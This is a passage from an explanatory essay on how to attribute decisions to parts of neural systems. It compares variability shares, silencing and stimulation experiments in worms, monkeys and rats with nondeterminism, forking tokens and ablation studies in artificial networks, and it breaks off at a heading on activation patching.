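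Gordus and colleagues describe RIM and the sensory input as competing to control AIB, which leaves open whether RIM makes the decision or interferes with it. RIM's output helps explain why a worm ignores the smell on one trial and responds on the next, but not why the smell suppresses reversals, because the smell does this more reliably without RIM's chemical synapses.

Even so, "interference" may be the wrong word for what RIM does. Stimulating RIM makes worms reverse, so it has a normal role in the behaviour. Worms also reverse much more often just after leaving food than an hour later, and Gordus and colleagues presume that activity in RIM and AVA differs between the two times. If so, the state of the circuit carries information about recent food. An experimenter who controls only the smell would see this information as noise, although it is an unrecorded input of the kind Koulakov and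 colleagues had in mind.

The team also studied only part of the circuit. Dozens of other neurons have activity that correlates with that of the neurons studied, and some probably take part in the decision. Most of the imaging used a paralysing drug that could have changed the neurons' activity, although the interneurons also switched states and responded unpredictably in control recordings without the drug.

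### Where choices vary in rats and people

In larger brains, researchers have tried to identify the stage of processing at which variability enters, rather than the neurons responsible. Brunton, Botvinick and Brody (2013), in *Rats and Humans Can Optimally Accumulate Evidence for Decision-Making*, played randomly timed clicks on the left and right to rats and people, who had to keep a running total to choose the side with more clicks. Noise added by each click grows with the number of clicks, while noise in the memory of the total grows with time. If the memory is noisy, ten clicks spread over a second should be harder to judge than the same ten in half a second. Brunton and colleagues fitted a model to the timing of the clicks on each trial and estimated that the memory added no noise in either species, and that most of the variability entered with each new piece of evidence.

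In *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (2016), Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues separated three stages of decisions that required people to combine several ambiguous cues: perceiving the cues, drawing an inference from them, and selecting a response. Imperfect inference alone accounted for most of the suboptimal choices. About two thirds of that effect came from random imprecision in the inference, and the rest came from systematic departures from the best way of combining the cues.

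These results need not conflict, even though one study points to the sensory evidence and the other to inference. Noise that enters with every click could arise in hearing the click or in adding it to the total, and counting clicks cannot distinguish between the two.

A stage's share of the variability also depends on the task. If inference adds noise with a variance of 1 for each cue, and selecting a response adds noise with a variance of 4 regardless of the number of cues, inference accounts for 33 percent of the variance with two cues and 80 percent with sixteen.

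The inference stage also determines which evidence leads to which choice, so at this coarse level both questions about a decision can have the same answer. Within the stage, however, some neurons may combine the evidence while others add most of the noise, as with units A and B.

### Networks without noise

Trained artificial networks usually have no internal noise, so the same input always produces the same output. Every term in the formula for the variability share is then zero, and so is their sum, which leaves the shares undefined. As with the strongly driven chain, variation in the output is attributed to the input. This is a reasonable answer if we want to know why a language model said yes on one occasion and no on another, because it was asked different questions. But it does not explain how the model got from the question to the answer, and it would apply equally to a network that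 answered every question wrongly.

A language model that always chooses its most probable token can still give different answers to the same question. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models this way under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size (the number of requests the hardware handles together). Across these combinations, the standard deviation of one model's accuracy on problems from a mathematics competition was 9.15 percentage points with a common 16-bit number format and zero with 32-bit numbers.

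The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can affect a sum. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Yuan and colleagues show a case where such errors reversed the ranking of two candidate tokens. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75 percent and "have" 43.91 percent. In another, "have" had 46.65 percent and "know" 46.64 percent. The two answers differed from that token on.

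Yuan and colleagues suggest that the order of addition varies with the timing of parallel computations. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, disputes this. Repeating the same matrix multiplication on a graphics processor a thousand times gives exactly the same result every time. On a shared server, however, the batch size changes with the number of other people using it, and a different batch size can change the order of addition. The variation looks random to each user because the batch size is an input they cannot see.

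These tiny differences change the model's choice only when its two leading tokens have nearly equal scores. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small model's choices at 32,640 steps when it processed each text alone and in a batch of 32. The most probable token changed at 62 steps. All 62 were among the 1,405 steps where the scores of the two leading tokens differed by less than 0.05. Running the texts alone a second time changed nothing.

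On a server like this, the number of other users can determine whether a model solves a mathematics problem. Assigning credit by share of variability would therefore credit those users with the solution. Their number explains why the model failed one time and succeeded another, but not how it solves mathematics problems.

### Sampled words that settle an answer

Most language models also have randomness built into how they generate text. The network gives each possible next token a probability, and a random number generator picks one according to those probabilities. This noise enters after the last layer, but it affects everything the model computes from then on, because the chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step.

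We can divide the variability in a final answer among these random picks. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the text will end in outcome 1, given the prompt and the first $t$ tokens. A new token can move this probability up or down, but the average over all possible tokens, weighted by how likely the model is to pick them, equals the previous value. Successive changes are therefore uncorrelated, and their variances add up as they do in the ten-unit chain:

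$$q_0(1-q_0) = \sum_t \mathrm{E}\big[(q_t - q_{t-1})^2\big]$$

The left side is the variance of an outcome that equals 1 with probability $q_0$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose both outcomes are equally likely at the start, and the first token moves the probability of outcome 1 to either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances. The pick of the first token then contributes 0.16 of the total variance of 0.25, or 64 percent, and all the later picks together contribute the other 36 percent.

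Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for single tokens with large effects of this kind, which they call forking tokens. They first had GPT-3.5 write an answer using its most probable token at each step. At every position in that answer, they took each alternative token with a probability of at least 5 percent, had the model continue from it 30 times, and recorded the final answers.

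In one question, the model had to identify an American actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the model wrote "Mia" at token 34. After that, almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. In a physics problem, the answer settled when the model wrote the 9 of "9.8" (54 percent probability) instead of an 8 (29 percent). Some forks were at tokens that seemed unimportant. In a problem about electricity use, the most likely answer switched between $3,528 and $504 depending on whether the model opened a bracket.

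Forks were more common in some tasks than in others. Bigelow and colleagues found at least one abrupt change in the expected answer for 63 percent of problems that involved joining the last letters of names, 43 percent of exam questions and none of the problems about coin flips. They suggest that the model decides what to say as it goes, without a plan. This fits the finding that one token can change the answer, but the random pick is only part of the explanation. The network made "Mia" probable, and its learned connections made the rest of the answer follow from that name.

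Thirty continuations give a noisy estimate. If the true probability of an answer is 50 percent, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so some apparent forks could be sampling noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on two smaller models with hundreds of continuations for each alternative, and up to 1,000 in some cases. Much of the fluctuation disappeared. Answer probabilities stayed level or drifted slowly over long stretches and changed suddenly at only a few points. Forking tokens are therefore real, at least for the multiple-choice questions tested, but most tokens have little effect on the answer.

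Whole sentences can also be classed as deciding or relaying. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied 20 chains of reasoning that a model had written for difficult mathematics problems, averaging 144 sentences. In one test, they interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer immediately. Sentences that performed calculations changed these answers the most. In another test, they had the model continue 100 times from the point just before a sentence, and looked at the cases where the new sentence had a different meaning. In this test, the final answer depended most on sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps.

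The calculations were necessary for the answer, but they had less effect in the second test because sentences earlier in the plan had often already determined that the model would do them. Interrupting the model can therefore mistake a step that carries out an earlier decision for the decision itself, as can looking for the layer where an answer first becomes readable.

Replacing a sentence once can also make it seem less important than it is. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that models often restate the sentence's idea a few sentences later, so it measures the idea's contribution using only continuations in which the idea never reappears.

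*Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) places 83 percent of forks on one set of competition problems within or just after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation. This does not necessarily contradict the finding about plans, because the method uses the model's confidence to choose where to branch. Confidence can be low because an equation can be written in two ways that lead to the same answer, so a point of low confidence need not determine the outcome.

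All these experiments measure how much depends on a pick, but not why the network favours one token over another. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a few examples that bear on the second question. The researchers identified a direction in the internal activity of a small Llama model that favours frequent words and punctuation, and reduced its strength to 65 percent. The model always chose its most probable token, so no random picks were involved. In one problem, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" followed by a comma, and then left the person whose birthday it was out of the count. With the direction weakened, it wrote "invited" instead of the comma, included the missing person and got the right answer. The same change restored an omitted quantity in two other problems. These are selected examples, and the researchers do not present them as a full causal analysis. Still,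 the direction has no noise and therefore no variability share, yet changing its strength changed the answer.

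## What changes when a unit is silenced or stimulated

Silencing or stimulating a unit can reveal contributions that never vary from trial to trial. In the earlier example, unit A compared the evidence for two directions without adding noise, so its share of the variability was zero. Silencing it would reduce the network's choices to chance. But silencing a unit that only passes a signal on can have just as large an effect, and silencing a unit may have little effect if another unit can take over its work.

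Kupfermann and Weiss's tests for command neurons have yes-or-no answers. Experiments on decisions mostly use graded versions. To test necessity, the experimenter silences unit $n$ and measures the loss of accuracy:

$$P(\text{correct}) - P(\text{correct} \mid x_n = 0)$$

To test sufficiency, the experimenter raises the unit's activity by some amount $\delta$ and measures how much more often outcome 1 occurs:

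$$P(d=1 \mid x_n \to x_n+\delta) - P(d=1)$$

### Both tests on the ten-unit chain

Suppose each unit in the ten-unit chain adds noise with a variance of 1, and the chain receives an input of 3.2, so that it is correct on 84 percent of trials. Holding any of the first nine units at zero blocks the input, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. (Holding the tenth at zero leaves no outcome.) Silencing a noiseless relay inserted between units 5 and 6 has the same effect, so the necessity test cannot distinguish the relay from units that each supply a tenth of the variance.

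With no input, the units' noise determines every decision. Imagine running the same trial twice with the same noise, once normally and once with unit $n$ held at zero. The two final activities then share only the noise of the last $10-n$ units, and the outcomes differ with probability

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt{\frac{10-n}{10}}$$

Silencing unit 1 changes 10 percent of decisions, silencing unit 5 changes 25 percent, and silencing unit 9 changes 40 percent. Silencing a later unit has a larger effect because it also removes all the noise passing through that unit from earlier ones. To remove only a unit's own noise, the experimenter would have to set its activity to that of the unit before it, which changes 10 percent of decisions for every unit.

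| Unit | Decisions changed by holding it at 0 | Decisions changed by removing its own noise | Outcome 1 after adding 2 to its activity | Outcome 1 after holding it at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 74% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 10% | 74% | 81% |
| Noiseless relay after unit 5 | 25% | 0% | 74% | 81% |
| 9 | 40% | 10% | 74% | 98% |

Removing a unit's own noise is the only intervention that distinguishes unit 5 from the relay. Adding to a unit's activity measures its gain, which is 1 for every unit in this chain. Overriding a unit's activity favours late units for the same reason that silencing does.

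An animal never repeats a trial with the same noise, so an experimenter can observe only how often each outcome occurs. When there is no input, silencing a unit leaves those frequencies unchanged, as it did for the fifth unit earlier. The necessity test therefore requires a stimulus that favours one answer.

In a loop, silencing a unit also removes activity that would have returned to the other units through it. In the earlier loop of two equally noisy units with connections of strength 0.9, the non-output unit had a variability share of 45 percent. Silencing it removes 81 percent of the output variance, because the output unit also loses the part of its own noise that would have returned through the loop.

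Redundancy causes the opposite error. Suppose that units P and Q each copy the same noisy evidence, and that the decision is the sign of their sum. Silencing either unit halves the sum but never changes its sign, so every decision stays the same. Silencing both leaves the network with no evidence. Silencing one unit lowers accuracy only if more noise enters after P and Q. If each supplies evidence of 1 and the output unit adds noise with a variance of 1, accuracy falls from 98 to 84 percent. It would return to 98 percent if the output unit doubled the weight it gives to the remaining unit.

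The circuits that move a monkey's eyes are redundant in this way. *Methods matter* describes two structures, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus, that both connect directly to the brainstem cells controlling eye movements. Stimulating either one makes the eyes move, but neither is necessary for the movement. An animal that permanently loses one has trouble moving its eyes only for a while, whereas an animal that loses both has lasting trouble.

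### MT and the direction of motion

Silencing or stimulating the motion area MT changes how monkeys judge moving dots. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reports that a toxin was used to destroy a few square millimetres of MT on one side of a monkey's brain. The next day, the monkey needed three to eight times as many dots moving together to judge their direction reliably on the affected side of its visual field. It still judged motion normally on the other side, and on the affected side it could still tell how a pattern of stripes was oriented, so the damage had impaired motion judgments in particular.

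The monkey recovered within a week of daily practice. Another monkey, which lost all of MT on one side, improved after the first week but never recovered fully. Some of the recovery must therefore have come from routes outside MT.

Newsome and colleagues point out that damage alone does not show what MT contributes, because MT might supply only a steady background drive to another area that works out the direction. Stimulation experiments by Salzman and others in the same group are evidence against this. Neighbouring MT neurons respond best to similar directions of motion, so a weak current can activate a small cluster of neurons that mostly share a preferred direction. The researchers applied such a current on a randomly chosen half of the trials while the dots were on the screen.

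Stimulation in MT reliably changed three monkeys' judgments of motion direction at 30 of 62 sites. At 29 of those 30, the monkeys chose the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. One of the larger effects was equivalent to making another 20 percent of the dots move in that direction. In one case, stimulating two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart pushed the choices in opposite directions. A background drive could not produce opposite effects, so the direction signals in MT must influence the decision.

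Stimulating while the monkey watches the dots also partly meets Kupfermann and Weiss's demand for normal activity. *Playing the electric light orchestra* explains that the artificial signal should combine with the one the dots evoke, which could make the overall pattern more like one the brain produces by itself. But these experiments establish only that MT lies on the path to the decision and has a gain. The results would be the same if MT only relayed direction signals from earlier areas without adding noise.

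### LIP: a strong correlation without a clear deficit

LIP neurons have much higher choice probabilities than MT neurons, and their activity gradually rises or falls as evidence accumulates for or against one of the two places the monkey can look to answer. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, tested whether silencing LIP would also have a larger effect than silencing MT. They injected muscimol, a drug that silences cell bodies but spares nerve fibres passing through, and confirmed with nearby electrodes that the neurons had stopped firing.

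Silencing MT in six sessions reduced the monkeys' sensitivity to motion by 68.5 percent. When the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the drug had not affected, performance recovered within the same session. Silencing LIP in 21 sessions reduced sensitivity by 3.7 percent, which was not statistically significant, and produced no consistent bias. Given the variation between sessions, the true loss could be as high as about 9 percent. The experiment therefore rules out a large contribution from LIP that nothing else could replace, but not a small one.

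The drug did affect behaviour in another task. When the monkeys could look at either of two remembered targets, they chose the one on the side opposite the silenced area about 9 percent less often. Katz and colleagues also checked whether other areas were compensating for the silenced one, and found that performance on the motion task did not change within or between sessions. In six further experiments, they put both targets on the affected side to limit how much the other hemisphere could compensate, and again found no clear impairment.

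A decade earlier, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen had found that stimulating LIP does change decisions (*Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*). They stimulated clusters of neurons that represented one of the two targets, at 24 sites in two monkeys. The monkeys chose that target more often, as if an extra 2.1 percent of the dots for one monkey, and 1.0 percent for the other, had been moving towards it. They were also quicker to choose it and slower to choose the other target. The current never triggered an eye movement by itself, and it did not alter reaction times on trials that required a movement but no decision.

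Hanks and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which noisy evidence accumulates until the total reaches one of two limits, each producing a different choice. Stimulation could add to the evidence arriving at each moment, or add to the total and so give one choice a head start. In one monkey, the effects of stimulating MT matched those of adding evidence equal to 9.3 percent of the dots, with no head start. The effects of stimulating LIP matched those of a head start of about 17 percent of the distance to the limit, with no reliable change in the evidence.

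In the simplest version of this model, when the dots have no overall direction, such a head start raises the frequency of one choice from 50 to 58 percent. It shortens the time to reach that choice by about 12 percent and lengthens the time to reach the other by about 10 percent. The stimulation results therefore suggest that MT supplies evidence and LIP holds the running total.

Katz and colleagues object that electric current can spread along nerve fibres to connected areas, so some of the effect may have arisen outside LIP. But the two findings would be compatible even if the whole effect arose in LIP. In the redundant pair, raising P's activity shifts the sum and changes some decisions, although silencing P changes none.

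### Two replies

When Katz and colleagues silenced LIP, one answer target lay in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons represented, and the moving stimulus lay elsewhere. They acknowledged that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the stimulus in the affected part. In 2019 Zhou and Freedman published a study of LIP's role in interpreting images. In their task, described in UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, monkeys reported the direction of moving dots by looking at a green or a red spot. A drug that silenced LIP impaired these judgments until it wore off. The researchers then recorded from the same neurons and found that their activity correlated strongly with the kinds of decision that the drug had impaired.

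Freedman concludes that LIP matters more for interpreting what the animal sees than for planning where it will look. *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* (2025) cites other recordings that support a role beyond planning movements, in which LIP neurons reflected a monkey's judgment before the monkey could know which movement it would need to report it. On this view, Katz and colleagues silenced LIP but did not test the part of the task where it matters most.

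Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, found an impairment even with an answer target in the affected part of the visual field. Two of their four monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. The researchers first mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey plans an eye movement, which extended over 6 to 10 millimetres of LIP in one direction. They silenced about one and a half times the volume of cortex that Katz and colleagues had. They used muscimol in three monkeys. In the fourth, they gave the neurons an artificial receptor and silenced them with a drug that activates it.

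In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before the drug. Across sessions that began with a clear bias, they were correct on about 60 percent of early trials when that target was the right answer, compared with 80 to 100 percent when the other target was right.

The bias then shrank over a few hundred trials and had almost gone by about 500. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, it was also weaker in later sessions than in earlier ones. Electrode recordings showed that the neurons were still silent. At the end of the experiment, two of the monkeys still preferred treats on the unaffected side when offered one on each side, so the compensation was specific to the task they had been practising. Jeurissen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the brain compensated within a single trial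 for the suppression of MT neurons.

Compensation could hide an effect from anyone who averages over a whole session. Katz and colleagues' median session had 409 trials, and a bias that starts at 20 percentage points and fades evenly to zero over 400 trials averages only 10 points over those trials. But Katz and colleagues had looked for such fading and found none. Jeurissen and colleagues think that the smaller injections left many relevant neurons active, which would have made the effect weaker and the compensation faster. They also suggest that the conspicuous moving patterns in the earlier study gave the monkeys little reason to accumulate evidence over time. Katz and colleagues had also found no impairment with ordinary moving dots, but they ran only two sessions of that test.

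Neither explanation has been tested directly. The result from the first 100 trials is still strong evidence that LIP normally influences these decisions, since it appeared in four monkeys, in two tasks and with two methods of silencing neurons. It also shows why failing to find a deficit is weak evidence against a contribution, because, as Jeurissen and colleagues point out, an area can contribute to a decision without being necessary for it.

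Silencing LIP on one side biased the monkeys toward one answer, much as a change in the expected reward would, but had no consistent effect on how well they used the evidence. This bias does not settle what LIP contributes. Jeurissen and colleagues point out that the LIP on the other side still represents the evidence for both answers.

The kind of change can be more informative than its size. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* (2023) reports that silencing one side of the superior colliculus also biased choices but, unlike silencing LIP, made monkeys wait for more evidence. Their reaction times rose most when the motion was weak, by about five times the delay the drug caused in a simple eye movement. Their choices also became more sensitive to the motion because they accumulated more evidence before answering. Measuring only the loss of accuracy would have missed the colliculus's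 role in ending the decision.

### Side effects of sudden silencing

Silencing a unit can also impair decisions even when the unit carries no information about the stimulus. Suppose that unit D receives evidence that varies around zero, plus a constant 5 from unit T, and produces outcome 1 when the total exceeds 5. Because T's input is constant, it carries no information about the stimulus. If an experimenter suddenly silences T, the total almost never exceeds 5, so D almost always gives the same answer, whatever the evidence. If D has time to lower its threshold to zero, its decisions return to normal. T would therefore seem essential if it were silenced briefly, but irrelevant if it were destroyed and D were tested some weeks later.

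In 2015, Otchy and colleagues compared temporary and permanent interventions in rats and songbirds. Williams, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, reports that suddenly altering activity in an area could affect behaviour very differently from destroying the same area. One explanation is that a sudden change also disturbs other areas that depend on the silenced one. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), the optogenetics pioneer Karl Deisseroth said he was not surprised, since the brain operates on several time scales and any one manipulation may reveal only part of how it works.

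Recovery after permanent damage does not prove that the lost area was like T. The area may have supplied only a background drive, or other units may have learned to do its work, and silencing experiments alone cannot distinguish between these possibilities. The monkey with the small MT lesion recovered within a week, but stimulation experiments showed that MT's direction signals influence the choice.

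Side effects can also occur close to the target. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals* (2021), researchers used light to silence neurons in the upper layers of monkey V1. This strongly suppressed activity where they aimed the light but also destabilized the responses of neighbouring neurons. Some fell silent, some responded more strongly, and others did a mixture of both. A change in behaviour could come from any of these neurons.

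Silencing a larger region makes such effects more likely, but silencing a smaller one may leave enough of the target intact for it to function. *What can we learn from inactivation studies* describes this trade-off for every method of silencing the cortex. It also applies to the dispute over LIP, because the larger injections that revealed a bias were also more likely to reach neighbouring areas.

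### Combining correlation with silencing

Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, use both kinds of evidence to estimate how heavily the brain relies on each of two areas. In their model, areas X and Y each provide an estimate of the stimulus that is right on average but noisy. The brain multiplies these estimates by weights $a_X$ and $a_Y$, which add up to 1, and sums the results. If the noise in the two estimates is independent, with variances $\varepsilon_X$ and $\varepsilon_Y$, the variance of the final estimate is

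$$V = a_X^2\,\varepsilon_X + a_Y^2\,\varepsilon_Y$$

The smallest difference the animal can reliably judge is proportional to the square root of this variance. When Y is completely silenced, the brain has only X's estimate, so the animal's performance reveals $\varepsilon_X$. Silencing X reveals $\varepsilon_Y$ in the same way.

The correlations supply the rest. For each area, the researchers divide the measured correlations between its neurons and the choice by the correlations they would expect if the brain weighted the areas in the best possible way. In the model, this ratio is

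$$\beta_X = \frac{a_X\,\varepsilon_X}{V}$$

and likewise for Y. Dividing one by the other gives the relative weights:

$$\frac{a_X}{a_Y} = \frac{\beta_X}{\beta_Y}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_Y}{\varepsilon_X}$$

Suppose that the brain gives the two areas equal weight, that X has a variance of 1 and that Y has a variance of 3. The final estimate then has a variance of 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. Silencing Y leaves X's variance of 1, so performance doesn't change, because removing Y's noise makes up for losing its information. Silencing X raises the variance to 3, and the smallest difference the animal can judge grows by 73 percent. Yet Y correlates more strongly with the choice, since its estimate has a correlation of 0.87 with the final one, compared with 0.50 for X. The formula recovers the equal weights, since $\beta_X/\beta_Y$ is 1/3 and $\varepsilon_Y/\varepsilon_X$ is 3.

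Researchers had found the same pattern in monkeys judging whether they were heading left or right of straight ahead. Neurons in area VIP correlated more strongly with the choice than neurons in area MSTd, but silencing MSTd impaired the judgments and silencing VIP did not. When the monkeys relied on their sense of balance, the correlations were about 1.1 times what the best weighting would produce in MSTd and about 2.4 times in VIP.

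To turn these figures into weights, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues needed to know how noise is shared across whole populations, which nobody had measured. They tried two assumptions about this, and both could account for the effects of silencing.

| | If recording more neurons always adds information | If some noise looks exactly like a change in the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Best ratio of MSTd's weight to VIP's | 2.8 | 9 |
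| Ratio inferred from the data | 0.8 | 14 |
| Expected change in MSTd's correlations when VIP is silent | 2.2 times | 0.9 times |

The brain relies on VIP too much under the first assumption and too little under the second, although in the second case the margins of error on 9 and 14 overlap. The predictions in the last row differ, so an experimenter could decide between the assumptions by silencing VIP and measuring whether MSTd's correlations with the choice roughly double or stay about the same.

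The method assumes that signals flow one way and that the brain does not learn to use the remaining area differently after the other is silenced. The fading bias in Jeurissen and colleagues' monkeys suggests that the second assumption can fail within a few hundred trials. If the areas form a loop, silencing one also changes the noise in the other, so the variance the other had before silencing can no longer be inferred from performance.

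Hou, Laamerad and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex*, measured correlations inside the silenced area. Muscimol stops neurons from firing impulses, but a weaker electrical signal, the local field potential, persists because it partly reflects input from elsewhere. Two monkeys judged motion while the researchers recorded this signal in MT, and two judged form while they recorded it in V4, an area involved in recognizing shapes. Silencing either area impaired the monkeys' judgments, so the researchers matched the difficulty of the trials before and after the drug to keep performance comparable.

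The choice probability of fluctuations between 30 and 70 cycles per second was 0.526 before silencing and 0.521 after it. For fluctuations between 70 and 150 cycles per second, it fell from 0.521 to 0.501, which is indistinguishable from chance. Hou and colleagues conclude that the slower fluctuations reflect input with no causal role in the choice and that the faster ones reflect signals that contribute to it.

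The slower signal persisted after silencing, which is good evidence that activity can match a choice without influencing it through the area's own output. The same input may still come from units elsewhere that do contribute. The case for the faster signal is weaker. Hou and colleagues argue that it still carried some information about the stimulus after silencing, but in MT a decoder's accuracy had fallen to 52 percent. Fast fluctuations also closely follow the impulses of nearby neurons, so silencing those neurons would remove the match with the choice even if they had only reflected a choice made elsewhere.

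## Removing and replacing activity in artificial networks

Unlike an animal, an artificial network without internal noise can repeat a trial exactly. The experimenter runs the network normally, then runs it again on the same input with one unit changed, and any difference in the output comes from that change. Recording every other unit in both runs also shows how the rest of the network responds. But the experimenter still has to choose what activity to substitute for the unit's own, and different choices can lead to different conclusions about the unit's contribution.

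### Zero, the mean or a value from another input

Zero ablation sets a unit's activity to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over many inputs. Resample ablation sets it to the value the unit had on another input, picked at random.

Unit T in the previous section always sends 5 to a unit that also receives varying evidence. That unit produces outcome 1 when its total input exceeds 5. An experimenter can try the same replacements on the ten-unit chain if ten independent input features take the place of the ten noises, so that a run can be repeated exactly. The table gives the share of decisions that each replacement changes.

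| Replacement | Unit T | Unit 5 of the ten-unit chain |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | about 50% | 25% |
| Its mean | 0% | 25% |
| Its value on another input | 0% | 33% |

Mean and resample ablation correctly show no effect for T, but zero ablation leaves the total below the threshold on almost every input. Unit 5 has an average of zero, so zero and mean ablation are the same for it. Resampling changes more decisions because it removes five features of the current input and adds five from an unrelated one.

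Mean ablation can also do more damage than zero ablation, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) found in networks that classify small photographs (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*). One possible reason is that many units in such networks are inactive for most images. A unit whose activity is 0 for 90 percent of images and 10 for the rest has a mean activity of 1. Zero ablation changes its activity for only 10 percent of images, while mean ablation changes it for all of them, to a value it never normally takes.

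Resample ablation gives a unit a value that it sometimes takes, but perhaps never alongside the current activity of the other units. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that any ablation can put a network into a state that no input would produce. The network never encountered such states in training, so its response may reveal little about how it normally works.

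### Units that respond to one class

Morcos and colleagues used zero ablation to test whether the units most selective for one class of image matter most for classification. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then removed one unit at a time from trained networks and measured how much the networks' errors grew.

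In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. This negative correlation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, selective units were no more important than others. Using mutual information instead of selectivity gave similar results. In these networks, how well a unit's activity matched the image's class was a poor guide to the unit's importance.

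But overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) raises this objection for a network that sorts scenes into 365 categories. If the categories are equally common, failing completely on one lowers overall accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points. When accuracy was measured for each class, removing highly selective units did harm the recognition of specific classes. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), however, in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, put the strength of the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the largest drop in accuracy for any one class at only about 0.22. Some selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

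Removing units one at a time can also miss a property that redundant units share. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, therefore controlled how selective the units became during training. A network learns by minimizing a measure of its errors, and they changed this measure to

$$\text{errors} - \alpha \times \text{average selectivity}$$

so that a negative $\alpha$ discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it. In an 18-layer network trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, lowering the average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 raised accuracy from 51.6 to 53.6 percent. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy, eventually to about 25 percent. A network trained on CIFAR-10 lost only about 2 points when its selectivity fell to a twentieth of the usual level. Leavitt and Morcos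 also checked that the selectivity had not simply moved from single units into combinations of units.

These results show that networks can learn to classify images without selective units, but an ordinary network that has such units may still have learned to rely on them.

*Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) describes experiments that removed groups of units from four standard image networks. Linear probes rank highly selective units as the most important, but this ranking was only weakly related to the damage that removal caused. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the damage better. This may be partly because silencing a unit that was barely active changes little.

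### Contributions instead of activity

Selectivity describes what makes a unit active, but not what its activity does to the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, calculate this effect, which they call the unit's contribution. A simple estimate multiplies the unit's activity by the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with that activity. For their main analyses they use integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over a series of steps. If the steps start from a layer with no activity, unit $j$'s contribution is

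$$c_j = h_j \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_j}(t\,h)\,dt$$

where $h$ lists the activities of all units in the layer, $h_j$ is the activity of unit $j$, $y$ is the output, and $t$ scales the whole layer from zero to its actual activity.

Suppose the output is the product of two units with activities of 2 and 3. The gradients are 3 and 2, so the simple estimate gives each unit a contribution of 6, although the output is only 6. The average gradients are half as large, so integrated gradients gives each unit 3, and the contributions add up to the output.

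Melander and colleagues calculated how much each channel in ResNet-50, an image classifier, contributed to the score of the winning class for each of 50,000 photographs. A channel is a set of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds each photograph's list of contributions from a few modes, which are groups of channels that tend to act on the output together.

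Activity in this network cannot fall below zero, but contributions can, so a very active channel may count against the winning class, which its activity alone would not show. At every layer, contributions were concentrated in fewer channels than activity was, so much of the activity contributed little to the answer. In early layers, channels with strong positive contributions at some places in the image tended to have strong negative ones at others, but this tendency weakened in later layers. Modes of contributions matched the image classes better than modes calculated from activity, especially in the middle layers.

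The researchers tested the modes by ablation, removing 2 percent of the channels, chosen from the two modes most closely related to black widow spiders. This made the network much worse at recognizing these spiders but hardly affected other classes. When the researchers kept only such channels, the network could recognize almost nothing else. They needed to remove fewer channels to abolish recognition of a class when they chose them by contribution rather than by activity. Small groups of units can therefore be essential for one class, even though the selectivity of single units does not reliably identify them.

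However, contributions do not distinguish deciding units from relays. In the example trial of the ten-unit chain, unit 4 received −0.4 and added 0.9, so its activity and its contribution were both 0.5. That contribution combines what the unit received with what it added. A noiseless relay placed after unit 4 would also have a contribution of 0.5.

### Activation patching

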